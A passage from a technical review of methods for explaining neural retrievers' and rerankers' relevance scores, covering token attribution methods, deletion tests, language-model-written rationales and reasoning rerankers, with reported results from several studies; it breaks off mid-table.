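Each bracket is a change in an embedding between a reference and a text, so we can apply integrated gradients to every coordinate of it. Let $J_a$ be a table whose entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is the average gradient of embedding coordinate $k$ with respect to input number $i$, along the line from $r_a$ to $a$. This is the integrated Jacobian. The first bracket then equals $J_a(a-r_a)$, the second equals $J_b(b-r_b)$, and their product splits into the terms

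$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j .$$

A program approximates each average by calculating the gradient at $N$ evenly spaced points along the line, then adds up all the terms that belong to the same two tokens. With 768 numbers per token, each cell of the final table is a sum of 589,824 terms. The algebra also works if the query and the document have different encoders, as in DPR.

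In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the table matches "coffee" with "coffee" and also relates "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, a link that highlighting shared words would miss.

### What the reference input changes

A toy encoder shows how much the attributions depend on the reference. It represents each token by a single number and adds the numbers up. If the query is (3, 1) and the document is (2, 2), the score is 4 × 4 = 16. With 0 as the reference for every token, the four query-document token pairs contribute 6, 6, 2 and 2, so the second query token contributes a quarter of the score. With 1 as the reference, we first subtract 1 from every token. The query becomes (2, 0) and the document becomes (1, 1), so the pairs contribute 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the second query token contributes nothing.

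Both tables are exact. The second adds up to 4, which matches the left-hand side of the identity, 16 − 8 − 8 + 4. But two references can give different shares for the same encoder and texts, so a correct total doesn't guarantee correct shares. Möller and colleagues call their attributions provably correct, and say they faithfully explain a prediction, because they add up to it.

As their reference, they use a sequence of padding tokens, which carry no content, of the same length as the text. An encoder doesn't normally turn padding into a zero vector, so the three extra terms in the identity would remain. To remove them, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding $c$ from every embedding. The score of a query embedding $x$ and a document embedding $y$ then becomes

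$$(x-c)\cdot(y-c)=x\cdot y-x\cdot c-c\cdot y+c\cdot c .$$

The term $c\cdot y$ differs between documents, so the shift can change a ranking. The exact method also requires replacing cosine similarity with the dot product, because a zero vector has no direction. Both changes require fine-tuning, so the method explains an adjusted model, not the one a search engine already uses.

Möller and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest. Their best adjusted model's cosines had a correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. But the attributions explain the adjusted model's dot product, whose correlation with the ratings was only 82.6. A 2024 follow-up avoids the adjustment by approximating the attributions for off-the-shelf models. Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, report that these approximations correlate sufficiently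 with the exact attributions.

### The layer that a heatmap explains

Möller and colleagues tested their method mainly by checking how closely the attributions matched the score. For their best model, tracing the score back to the ninth of twelve layers gave an average error of 0.005 with 50 points on the line. For the seventh layer, they needed 1,000 points to reach an error of 0.002. For layers closer to the input, the error had not begun to converge even with 2,500 points. A model based on RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input.

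The vectors at the ninth layer are already contextual, so a heatmap for that layer has the same labelling problem as ColBERT's grid, though probably to a lesser degree, since fewer layers have mixed the tokens. In principle, more computing power can eliminate the error, which must shrink as the number of points grows.

Computing attributions even a few layers before the output changes the explanation. In one sentence pair, the word "poorly", which reverses the meaning of its sentence, contributes negatively at layers 7 and 11 but not at the final output. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of the attributions to layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those to the output were positive. In a model with mean pooling, the output attributions are essentially the terms of the mean-pooling formula, adjusted for the reference. That formula splits the score exactly, but here it did not show which words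 counted against a match.

### BiLRP and DecompX

BiLRP divides the similarity score among token pairs without averaging over a path. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one output number, divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the input. BiLRP applies LRP to each coordinate of both embeddings and multiplies the results.

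In the toy vectors from the first section, the first coordinate is 0.6 for the query and 0.8 for the document, which adds 0.48 to the score. Suppose LRP traces 0.5 of the query's 0.6 to "guy", and 0.6 of the document's 0.8 to "villain". The pair "guy" and "villain" then receives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the 0.48. BiLRP does this for every coordinate and adds up each pair's shares.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) tests BiLRP on a BERT-based model trained to predict how many nouns two sentences share. The right explanation should therefore consist of pairs of identical nouns. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with this ideal, compared with 0.67 for directly comparing token embeddings and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives. The test is better than most, but the ideal table is based on the task rather than on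 how the network works. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so it solved the task well, though perhaps not entirely by matching identical nouns.

In a second test, Vasileiou and Eberle started with an empty sentence, added the tokens of the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best across the models and datasets. But they got each token's importance by adding up the scores of all its pairs, so a method that found the right tokens and paired them wrongly would have done just as well.

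DecompX takes a different route. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for every input token, and pass the parts separately through all the layers. For retrieval, this gives one set of parts $u_i$ that add up to the query embedding and another set $w_j$ that add up to the document embedding, so

$$e_q\cdot e_d=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot w_j .$$

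The formula resembles the one for mean pooling, but $u_i$ is the part of the embedding that came from input token $i$, not the contextual vector at its position. This formula also works for CLS pooling.

Some steps of the network, such as the nonlinear activation function, don't split naturally into parts. DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies every part by the resulting factor, so the parts still add up. Suppose the parts are 3 and −1 and the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The input and output are both 2, so the factor is 1 and the parts remain 3 and −1. Without the first part, however, the function would receive −1 and return 0, not −1. A part is therefore a share of the actual result, and doesn't predict what would happen without the other parts. DecompX also has to distribute the network's constant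 terms among the tokens, and Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that other ways to do this are possible.

The DecompX paper tested its method on text classifiers by masking the tokens it ranked highest. On film reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell to 40.8%, averaged over different amounts of masking. Masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients left it at 64.5%. Keeping only the top 10% of tokens ranked by DecompX lowered accuracy by just 2.6 percentage points from 92.9%. These are strong results, but a classifier has one input, so the experiments don't directly test attributions to pairs of query and document tokens.

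BiLRP and DecompX both simplify the encoder by treating its attention weights, which determine how much information each token gets from the others, as fixed. If a word such as "not" mainly changes those weights, both methods would give it too little credit and instead credit the words that received the attention. Integrated Jacobians include this effect because they calculate gradients through the whole network.

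All of these methods need access to the model, and some are slow. BiLRP took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes per sentence pair on an older graphics card, because it requires a separate backward pass for each of the 768 coordinates of both embeddings. They can reuse a sentence's results when it occurs in another pair, which would help with ranking, where one query is compared with many documents.

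### Deleting words: LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation methods need only the retriever's scores. They change the text repeatedly and record how the scores change. Saha and colleagues call this approach model-agnostic because it makes no assumptions about the model's internals. The simplest version, occlusion, deletes one word or passage at a time.

LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the words that remain. Each word's coefficient is its importance. LIRME, a version for search, uses relative changes in a document's score. A word's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in score when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the document's words one at a time. Even 20 words have more than a million combinations, so programs usually work with a sample.

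The methods can give different results even on a small example. Suppose a passage contains "villain" and "Sauron", and its score stays at 0.8 unless both words are deleted, when it falls to 0.2. Occlusion gives each word an importance of 0, because deleting one leaves the other. The Shapley value of each word is 0.3, the average of the 0.6 it contributes when added first and the 0 it contributes when added second. LIME's result depends on which deletions it samples. If it never deletes both words at once, both coefficients are 0. If it weights all four combinations equally, both are 0.3, and its linear formula predicts 0.95 for the full passage instead of 0.8.

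All of these answers are calculated correctly. Occlusion shows what happens if we delete one word from the full passage, while the Shapley value divides the total effect fairly between the two words. A reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which of these it shows. Modarressi and colleagues left LIME and Shapley methods out of their comparison, citing earlier evidence that these methods were inefficient and unreliable, so their results don't show which approach is more faithful.

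These methods usually change only the document and give one value per word. For a pair, we could delete query word $i$, document word $j$, and both:

$$s(q,d)-s(q_{-i},d)-s(q,d_{-j})+s(q_{-i},d_{-j}) .$$

This has the same form as the identity behind integrated Jacobians, with the shortened texts as references. Checking a bright cell in any heatmap this way takes little compute, although deleting words can produce unnatural text.

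### How well short excerpts reproduce a ranking

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, tested occlusion on actual search results. For each of 54 queries, they took a ranker's top ten passages and found the parts of each passage whose removal changed its score most. They then ranked the passages using only these excerpts and measured the correlation with the original order, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

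| Ranker | Type | nDCG@10 | One sentence kept | Six five-word excerpts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word-based | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| ColBERT | late interaction | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.279 |
| TCT-ColBERT | single-vector | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| MonoT5 | reranker | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.184 |
| MonoElectra | reranker | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.264 |

The single-vector retriever had the lowest correlation with one sentence and nearly the lowest with short excerpts. Pandian and colleagues give Kendall's τ as an example of the measure. If they used it here, 0.294 means that about 65% of passage pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. The passages average only 3.4 sentences, so even a large part of the text was a poor substitute for the whole.

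This may not mean that TCT-ColBERT is harder to explain than ColBERT, which ranks equally well, because BM25 also reached only 0.400 and we can explain its scores completely. A single sentence is shorter than the full passage and leaves out matching words elsewhere in it, and both differences affect BM25. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the score depends on more text than the excerpt contains. The choice of excerpts may also matter. For passages, Pandian and colleagues ignored the sign of the change in score, so an excerpt could include text that had lowered it.

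Pandian and colleagues also used longer documents to measure how closely the chosen sentences resembled text that assessors had judged relevant. TCT-ColBERT scored 0.207, MonoT5 0.204 and BM25 0.202. The researchers conclude that TCT-ColBERT focuses more on the relevant parts, but the differences are small, and agreement with human judgements tests plausibility. When they kept more sentences per document, the excerpts mostly reproduced the ranking better but resembled the relevant text less.

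One of their examples shows how easily a reader can mistake highlighted passage words for evidence of an alignment with particular query words. For the query "What is the UN FAO?", they take the highlighted words as a sign that MonoElectra had connected "FAO" with "Food", "Agriculture" and "Organization". But occlusion changed only the passages, so it couldn't show which query word each of these had matched. One of the passages also contains "FAO" itself.

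An alignment rationale, which presents only the strongest token pairs as the reason for a score, is even harder to test. We can give a retriever an excerpt and check whether the score stays the same, but we can't give it a list of pairs, only the words in them, which it may combine differently.

### What a correct table can still hide

Even if every cell of a table were right, the brightest cells might not explain much of the score. Möller and colleagues sorted each example's token pairs by the size of their contributions and added these up. The top 5% of pairs averaged 77% of the score, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, because large negative contributions elsewhere can offset large positive ones. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points took at least 78% of all pairs. For two sentences of ten tokens each, that is 78 of 100 cells, too many to take in at a glance.

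A document's length can affect its score without appearing in any cell of the attribution table. In the earlier mean-pooling example, adding three unrelated sentences lowers the document's cosine with the query from 1 to 0.32. If we split this cosine by sentence, the matching sentence receives all of the 0.32 and the unrelated sentences receive 0, because their dot product with the query is 0. The table is exact, but it makes the added sentences look irrelevant, even though they lowered the score by reducing the matching sentence's share of the average. We can see this effect only by comparing the table with the one for the shorter document.

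Word order raises a similar problem. A name near the end of a document may receive a small share of the attribution because of its position or because of the words around it, and a table of attributions for one text can't separate the two effects.

Combinations of words are difficult because a table has to divide their joint effect. In the coffee example, "not good" means roughly "bad", but the table gives "not" and "good" separate cells. We can't tell from the value for the pair "good" and "bad" what "good" would contribute without "not", and that contribution might well have the opposite sign.

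Finally, token attributions don't show which concept the encoder matched. Suppose a method correctly assigns 30% of a score to "guy" and "villain". The encoder may have matched evil characters, people in general, or words that are common in writing about films. Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions show which pairs are relevant to a prediction, but not why. Vasileiou and Eberle go further and interpret their tables for biomedical sentences. The most relevant pairs for the model SGPT included "miR-223" with "regulates", but also "regulated" with "of". They suggest that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary than two other models, which relied on pairs such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". That may be true, but it is a hypothesis about the pairs that the method doesn't supply or test.

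### Using heatmaps to find hypotheses

Opitz and colleagues conclude that no attribution method can guarantee a faithful explanation, and that a single right explanation may not exist. They recommend treating each method as one piece of evidence and using the results to form hypotheses about where a model fails. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they don't share assumptions, so agreement between BiLRP and DecompX would count for less than agreement between either one and a deletion test.

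In their study of dense retrievers, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval failures using DecompX, which Fayyaz and Modarressi had developed together, to draw heatmaps of query and document tokens. One heatmap showed that "esteban gomez" in the query failed to match "estevao gomes" in the document. Others showed that names near the beginning of a document received larger shares of the attribution, that repeating a name increased its total, and that the answer received less than the name of the person or thing the question asked about.

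Each of these patterns had several possible causes. The name "estevao gomes" might have received a small share because of its spelling, because it is rare, or because the tokenizer splits it differently. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore used the heatmaps to choose which properties to test with their controlled edits, not as proof.

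## Explanations written by a separate language model

A heatmap might show that "guy" and "villain" contributed to a score, but readers have to work out why the two words go together. A language model can state a reason in a sentence, such as "This passage is relevant because it identifies Sauron as the villain." This kind of rationale is easier to read than a table of token pairs, and it can include ideas that neither the query nor the passage states.

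Usually, the retriever ranks the documents first. A program then prompts a separate language model to explain why one result fits the query, giving it both texts and sometimes the result's rank. The language model processes the texts with its own network and receives neither the retriever's embeddings nor any record of how the encoder produced them. Adding the embeddings to the prompt would hardly help, because their coordinates have no fixed meaning and the language model can't run the retriever's encoder to see what changes them. Because the prompt presupposes that the document fits, the language model will probably produce a reason even for a document that the retriever ranked last.

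### Swapping the retriever

Suppose one retriever gives the Sala Baker passage a cosine of 0.71 and ranks it first, while another gives it 0.48 and ranks it fortieth. If the writer receives only the query $q$ and the document $d$, its explanation is

$$e=W(q,d) .$$

Neither score appears in the formula, so the writer produces the same explanation for both retrievers, apart from random variation in wording. The explanation therefore can't account for the difference between them.

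The rationale may still be right about one retriever or both. If the name "Sauron" raised both scores, a rationale that cites the name gives a real cause. But we would need experiments on the retrievers to know that, because the language model would have written the same sentence even if the name had no effect.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) show in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that retrievers can respond differently to the same text. They fine-tuned small retrievers on 1,000 relevant query-document pairs, in a collection with about 200,000 other documents. In one version of the training data, 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others began with the string "[X]". In another, half of each group did. The retrievers trained on the first version were later worse at finding relevant documents without "[X]", while those trained on the second showed no such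 effect. A language model writing an explanation could detect "[X]" in a document, but could not determine from the document's text which retriever responded to the string.

### GenEx, a writer that knows nothing about the ranker

*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces GenEx, a language model that describes in a few words which aspect of the query a document covers. For the query "Obamacare" and a document about an additional tax, a good explanation would be "impacts on medicare tax".

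GenEx first encodes the query and the document separately. It then passes the document through query-attention layers, in which each document token takes in information only from the query's tokens and itself. Rahimi and colleagues added these layers because joining a short query to a long document gave the query too little influence on the document's vectors.

A decoder then writes the explanation one token at a time. It would tend to repeat the query, because query words are often frequent in relevant documents. To discourage this, masked-query decoding hides the vectors at the positions of query words in both the query and the document. The remaining document vectors still contain information about the query from the earlier layers. But the mask covers only exact matches, so for the query "OCD" GenEx produced the useless explanation "obsessive".

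Rahimi and colleagues built the training data from existing text, so nobody had to write explanations for it. Most of it, about 6.4 million examples, comes from Wikipedia, with an article's title as the query, a section as the document and the section's heading as the explanation. They also used the text of web links. When several links to a page began with the same words, they treated those words as the query and the rest of each link's text as an explanation.

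GenEx's training doesn't use any ranker's scores, so GenEx is an example of $W(q,d)$. Rahimi and colleagues describe their task as explaining results from a black-box ranker, but they also say GenEx has no information about the ranker. They trained it only on documents they treated as relevant to the query, and they leave explaining irrelevant documents to future work.

The first user study in the GenEx paper tested whether short explanations help people search. Workers read a description of what someone wanted to know and chose the right one of five sections from a Wikipedia article. They chose correctly 66% of the time with search snippets alone and 91% of the time when they also saw explanations. However, the explanations were simulated, not written by GenEx. They seem to have come from the section headings, which would make them nearly ideal for this task.

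A second study used GenEx's own explanations for 75 pairs of queries and documents. Most workers preferred GenEx's explanation to that of the keyword extractor TextRank for 73% of the pairs, and preferred TextRank's for 20%. When GenEx was compared with LIME, applied to the word-matching ranker TF-IDF, most workers preferred GenEx for 50% of the pairs and LIME for 32%. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "acceptable", workers gave GenEx's explanations 4.06 for grammar, 3.23 for relevance to the query and 3.07 for relevance to the document.

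The comparison with LIME shows why such preferences can't measure faithfulness. For the query "diversity" and a report on recruiting women scientists at Oxford, GenEx generated "women s career development", while LIME returned only "diversity". GenEx's explanation is far more informative about the report, but LIME's is the one that describes the report's score, because TF-IDF scores a document only on the words in the query.

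The paper's abstract also claims a great effect on user satisfaction, but neither study measured satisfaction directly. The studies support the narrower claims that good short explanations help people choose documents and that people often prefer GenEx's explanations to keywords.

### Giving the writer more information

If the writer also receives some information $I$ from the retriever, its explanation becomes

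$$e=W(q,d,I) ,$$

which can differ between retrievers if $I$ does. The swapping argument then no longer rules out a faithful explanation, but how much the writer can find out depends on what $I$ contains.

A score or rank alone explains very little, since a cosine of 0.71 could result from a matching name, a matching subject or a short document. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in credit scoring. They gave three language models an applicant's data, the loan's outcome and the predicted probability of default, and asked for the four features that mattered most to the prediction. On average, between 6% and 23% of the chosen features were among the real top four, depending on the language model and the scoring model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give about 17%.

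For one of the two scoring models, a logistic regression, Geng and colleagues could calculate each feature's contribution exactly, and the language models still reached only 6% to 20%. They probably named features that usually matter in lending. Adding two examples with the right rankings raised the overall range to between 18% and 52%. Newer language models than those tested, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, might guess better, but they would still be guessing. A language model that could draw on the published research on retrievers would have a similar problem, because the retriever it has to explain may not behave like a typical one.

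Token attributions are much more informative. When Geng and colleagues put the feature ranking in the prompt, the language models copied it with one error in 3,000 outputs, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. Such an explanation is about as faithful as the attributions it copies. But the task required only a list of names. A language model writing prose would probably add that "guy" and "villain" both refer to evil characters, which the attributions don't establish.

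Competing documents help a language model explain a ranking, but any two texts differ in many ways, and most of the differences may have had no effect on the ranking. Valentini and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing many documents at once. They trained a classifier on document embeddings from the retriever BGE-en-icl to estimate how likely a document is to be labelled relevant, regardless of the query. They then gave a language model 500 pairs of documents, each with one from the top quarter of these estimates and one from the bottom quarter, and asked it to describe how the two groups differed.

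A second language model used the description to sort 250 new documents into the two groups. It was right for 78% of Wikipedia paragraphs, 74% of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 69% of web pages and 59% of scientific abstracts, compared with 50% for guessing. On Stack Exchange, answers in the top group tended to explain theory, while those in the bottom group gave step-by-step instructions.

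This appears to be the closest recent test of written explanations against what a dense retriever has learned. The embeddings determine the groups, so they can influence the description, and a wrong description should fail on new documents. But the description doesn't explain any single score, and it can predict the groups without identifying the cause. Among otherwise similar documents, three dense retrievers found those with high estimates more easily, while the difference was much smaller for BM25. Valentini and colleagues caution that their results on real retrievers don't prove a causal link.

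The most useful information to give the language model would be how edits to the document change each retriever's score. Suppose that replacing "Sauron" with another name lowers the first retriever's score from 0.71 to 0.55, but the second's only from 0.48 to 0.47. The language model could then correctly report that the name affected the first retriever's score much more. The explanation would come from the edits, and the language model would only summarise them. It might also generalise too far from a few edits, so we would need to check its claims with new ones.

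### Letting the ranker read only the explanation

Instead of giving the writer more information, we can give the ranker less. Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, propose Select-And-Rank, which chooses some of a document's sentences and scores the document using only those. The chosen sentences also serve as the explanation. If the selector $\Psi$ gives every sentence a weight and the ranker is $\Phi$, the score is

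$$\hat y=\Phi(q,\hat d),\qquad \hat d=\text{the } k \text{ sentences with the highest weights in } \Psi(q,d) .$$

The ranker is a BERT model that takes the query and the chosen sentences together as input. Leonhardt and colleagues train it jointly with the selector, without labels for which sentences are right. Gradients can't pass through the choice of the top $k$ sentences because each sentence is either chosen or not. They therefore add random noise to the weights and use a smooth approximation of the choice to calculate gradients. After training, the system simply takes the top $k$.

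With 20 sentences per document, the simpler version of Select-And-Rank reached an nDCG@20 of 0.597 on a standard set of web queries, compared with 0.581 for a BERT ranker that read only the beginning of each document. On two other collections, it did slightly worse than the BERT ranker. Limiting the ranker to selected sentences therefore did little harm to ranking quality, although 20 sentences is a long explanation.

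The selected sentences include all the document text that the ranker used, unlike a rationale from a separate language model. Leonhardt and colleagues also tested the system on a flaw they created by adding the sentence "THIS IS A BUG." to every relevant document in the training and test data. The ranker learned to rely on this sentence, and the selector put it first in nearly every case. A separate language model might well have ignored it and described the document's subject.

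Leonhardt and colleagues ran a user study in which 80 participants judged whether documents were relevant, based on either the full text or 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences. Across 960 judgements, accuracy stayed roughly stable, and people were faster with fewer sentences. The researchers present this as evidence of faithfulness, by which they mean how well the sentences represent the document. The evidence for faithfulness in the sense used so far comes from the system's design, not from this study.

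The selected sentences don't fully explain the score. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker might rely on only some of them, and the selection doesn't show how the ranker turns them into a number. We also don't know why the selector chose those sentences. Its simpler version averages the token vectors of the query and of each sentence, passes each average through a small network layer and takes the dot product of the results. This is in effect a small single-vector retriever for sentences, so explaining its choices raises the same problems.

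The method also doesn't transfer directly to a retriever like DPR, which encodes each document before it receives the query and so can't select sentences based on the query. Select-And-Rank only reorders the results of a faster search, and its explanations don't cover that search.

### A good reason that had no effect on the score

An example from Leonhardt and colleagues shows how a sensible rationale can be wrong about a ranking. The query is the claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", and Wikipedia's article on rear admirals contains a sentence that refutes it. The selector left this sentence out of its top five and chose others, mostly about what various navies call the rank, and the article ranked 23rd.

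A separate language model with access to the whole article would probably cite the missing sentence, since it is the best reason to read the article. But the sentence can't have contributed to the score, because the ranker never received it.

A dense retriever encodes the whole passage, so we can't rule out a sentence's influence this way. Suppose a user asks about a locked box, and the generated explanation is that the top passage "states that the box is locked". This is true and relevant, but the NevIR results suggest that the retriever may well rank the same passage first for a question about an unlocked box. If it does, the fact that the box is locked doesn't explain why this passage ranked above a nearly identical one about an unlocked box.

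*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general test for classifiers. The test searches for words that change the prediction when inserted into the input, then checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, the classifier had to decide whether a description followed from a sentence about a man in a black suit. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the description changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the inserted word.

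Across four types of model and three datasets, they found such a case for 31% to 59% of test examples. These figures count only explanations that omit an inserted word, and they depend on how well the search works, so they don't measure the overall rate of unfaithfulness. Models that used a separate network to write the explanation did not consistently do better, even though the classifier received the explanation as part of its input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a related test to language models that explain their own answers.

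To adapt the test to a dense retriever, we could insert a sentence that lowers a document's score and check whether the language model's explanation mentions it. We would also need to insert sentences that leave the score unchanged. If the explanations mention both kinds equally often, the language model is responding to the document's text, not to the retriever's behaviour.

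## Explanations written by the ranking model itself

A dense retriever such as DPR turns texts into vectors and cannot write an explanation. Many rerankers, however, are language models, so the model that scores a passage can also write an explanation of the score. If two rerankers score the same passage differently, their explanations can differ too. A separate language model given only the query and the passage could not reflect that difference in its explanations.

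Having the ranking model write its own explanation removes one obstacle to a faithful rationale, but the model's account of its score can still be wrong. The evidence comes from rerankers and from language models that answer questions or judge summaries, so it applies only indirectly to dense retrievers.

A ranking model's written explanation can affect its score only if the model writes the explanation first. This is because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends only on the tokens before it.

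### Explaining a score that is already fixed

Ferraretto, Laitz and colleagues (2023), in *ExaRanker*, trained a reranker to output "true" or "false" and then a short explanation. They took 15,000 relevant and 15,000 irrelevant pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO and had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, explain each label. They then fine-tuned the small language model T5-base on the labels and explanations. If the reranker's first token is $t_0$, with probability $p_0$, the passage's score is

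$$s=\begin{cases}1+p_0 & \text{if } t_0 \text{ is "true"}\\ 1-p_0 & \text{if } t_0 \text{ is "false".}\end{cases}$$

A passage that receives "true" with a probability of 0.9 scores 1.9, and one that receives "false" with the same probability scores 0.1. The formula doesn't use the explanation, so Ferraretto and colleagues can stop the reranker after the first token without changing the scores, and they normally do this to save time.

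In one example, the query asks what medium radio waves travel through, and the passage states that an electromagnetic wave can travel through empty space. ExaRanker output "false" with the explanation that the question was about radio waves but the passage was about electromagnetic waves. Radio waves are electromagnetic waves, so the explanation seems to reveal the mistake.

The explanation may well reflect how ExaRanker reached its label, because the same network produced both from the same texts. But the network had already output the label "false" when it began to explain. Its training explanations also came from a model that was given the correct label and only had to justify it, so ExaRanker may have learned to justify whichever label comes first. Ferraretto and colleagues did not evaluate whether the explanations were correct, and they do not claim that their method makes a retriever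 interpretable.

The explanations did influence the ranking through training. With 5,000 relevant pairs, the reranker's average nDCG@10 on six other datasets was 46.4 when trained with explanations and 43.8 without. With 15,000 pairs, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points. Learning to write explanations evidently improved the reranker, but we can't tell from these results whether a particular explanation describes how the reranker reached a particular score.

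Ferraretto and colleagues also tried putting the explanation before the label instead of after it. On their validation queries, nDCG@10 fell from 68.0 to 58.4. They suspect this was because it is difficult to extract a ranking score from a longer output.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Later rerankers write their reasoning first. Rank1, from 2025, discusses the query and the passage at some length before it outputs "true" or "false". If $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the network's raw outputs for the two words, the score is

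$$R=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}} .$$

Both outputs depend on the query, the passage and the reasoning, so different reasoning can produce a different score for the same passage.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, tested whether a reranker's written reasoning improves its ranking. They compared three rerankers based on Qwen2.5. ReasonRR, their reproduction of Rank1, was trained on about 386,000 MS MARCO pairs with reasoning and verdicts from DeepSeek R1. StandardRR was trained on the same pairs and verdicts without the reasoning. ReasonRR-NoReason is ReasonRR with its reasoning replaced by a fixed sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

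Each reranker reordered the top 100 BM25 results for queries from MS MARCO and from BRIGHT, a benchmark designed to require reasoning. The table gives the average nDCG@10 for three model sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Reranker | MS MARCO, 1.5B | MS MARCO, 3B | MS MARCO, 7B | BRIGHT, 1.5B | BRIGHT, 3B | BRIGHT, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StandardRR | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
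| ReasonRR | 55.9 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| ReasonRR-NoReason | 56.7 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 11.6 | 23.4 | 30.8 |

StandardRR did best throughout. The 7B version of ReasonRR scored higher with its reasoning removed, rising from 57.4 to 58.8 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.8 on BRIGHT, even though its training had always included reasoning before the verdict.

The smallest model showed the opposite effect on BRIGHT, where removing the reasoning lowered nDCG@10 from 15.6 to 11.6. It apparently needed its reasoning for these queries, but it reranked poorly either way. The BM25 results it started from scored 27.0, helped by GPT-4 query expansions that the rerankers did not receive.

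At 7B, the reranker could rank well without writing out reasons, so the reasons it does write may not be how it determines a passage's relevance. They may still affect the score, because two different sets of scores can give similar average results.

### How the reasoning changed the scores

Reasoning pushed the scores to the extremes. On one set of test queries, the 7B version of ReasonRR scored 29.0% of passages above 0.9 and almost none between 0.1 and 0.9. When Jedidi and colleagues replaced its reasoning with the fixed sentence, 21.4% of the scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. For StandardRR, the figure was 11.4%.

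For the query "how to help a jammed finger", one passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions that a splint may help with both. ReasonRR's reasoning describes the passage as "somewhat relevant" and notes that it leaves out other treatments. But the reranker can only output one of two verdicts, so the text ends with "Therefore, the answer is true", and the passage scores 0.999. When the fixed sentence replaces the reasoning, the same network gives the passage 0.810. StandardRR gives it 0.374.

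Since the network, query and passage were the same in the first two cases, the reasoning must have raised the score from 0.810 to 0.999. A rationale from a separate language model could not have had this effect. Yet the text is a poor guide to the score, since "somewhat relevant" suggests a score near the middle. The conclusion seems to have overridden the reservations. We also can't tell whether the splint mattered. To find out, we could keep the last sentence and change the reasons before it, or delete the splint from the passage.

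Jedidi and colleagues think extreme scores explain why reasoning made the ranking worse. If one passage answers the question fully and another only in part, both may score above 0.99, and a tiny difference then decides their order. In support of this, reasoning generally made ReasonRR better at classifying passages as relevant or irrelevant, though worse at ranking them.

When ReasonRR wrote eight different pieces of reasoning for each passage and the scores were averaged, nDCG@10 rose to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT. The average for the jammed-finger passage was 0.877, about what seven texts ending in "true" and one ending in "false" would give. If that is what happened, the reranker wrote reasoning both for and against the same passage, and a user who saw only one of the texts would not know how uncertain the verdict was. About 20% of the averaged scores were between 0.1 and 0.9,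 so this kind of disagreement was probably fairly common.

These results cover only one family of language models, with up to seven billion parameters, and rerankers that score each passage separately. Larger models, or rerankers that compare several passages at once, may benefit more from reasoning.

### Which parts of the reasoning affect the ranking

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE³RANK*, use reasoning in a way that needs no verdict. A language model receives a question and 50 candidate passages and writes a reasoning text, called a trace. A scorer then processes the question, the candidates and the trace, and ranks the candidates by how much attention the trace's tokens direct at each of them. If $A_{tj}$ is the attention weight from trace token $t$ to token $j$, and the trace has $T$ tokens, candidate $i$ receives

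$$r_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{candidate } i}A_{tj} .$$

The scorer averages this over two attention heads, two of the network's many parallel attention calculations. The writer and the scorer are separate models, but they start from the same weights, and Yan and colleagues train them together. The trace is an input to the score, unlike a rationale written after the ranking.

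Yan and colleagues tested what the trace contributes by giving the trained four-billion-parameter scorer other texts instead. They repeated the shorter texts to match the length of the original trace. The table shows Recall@3, the percentage of relevant candidates ranked in the top three, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Text in place of the trace | Recall@3 |
|---|---|
| Original trace | 76.70 |
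| Trace without quotations from the candidates | 76.66 |
| Trace without the candidates' numbers | 76.65 |
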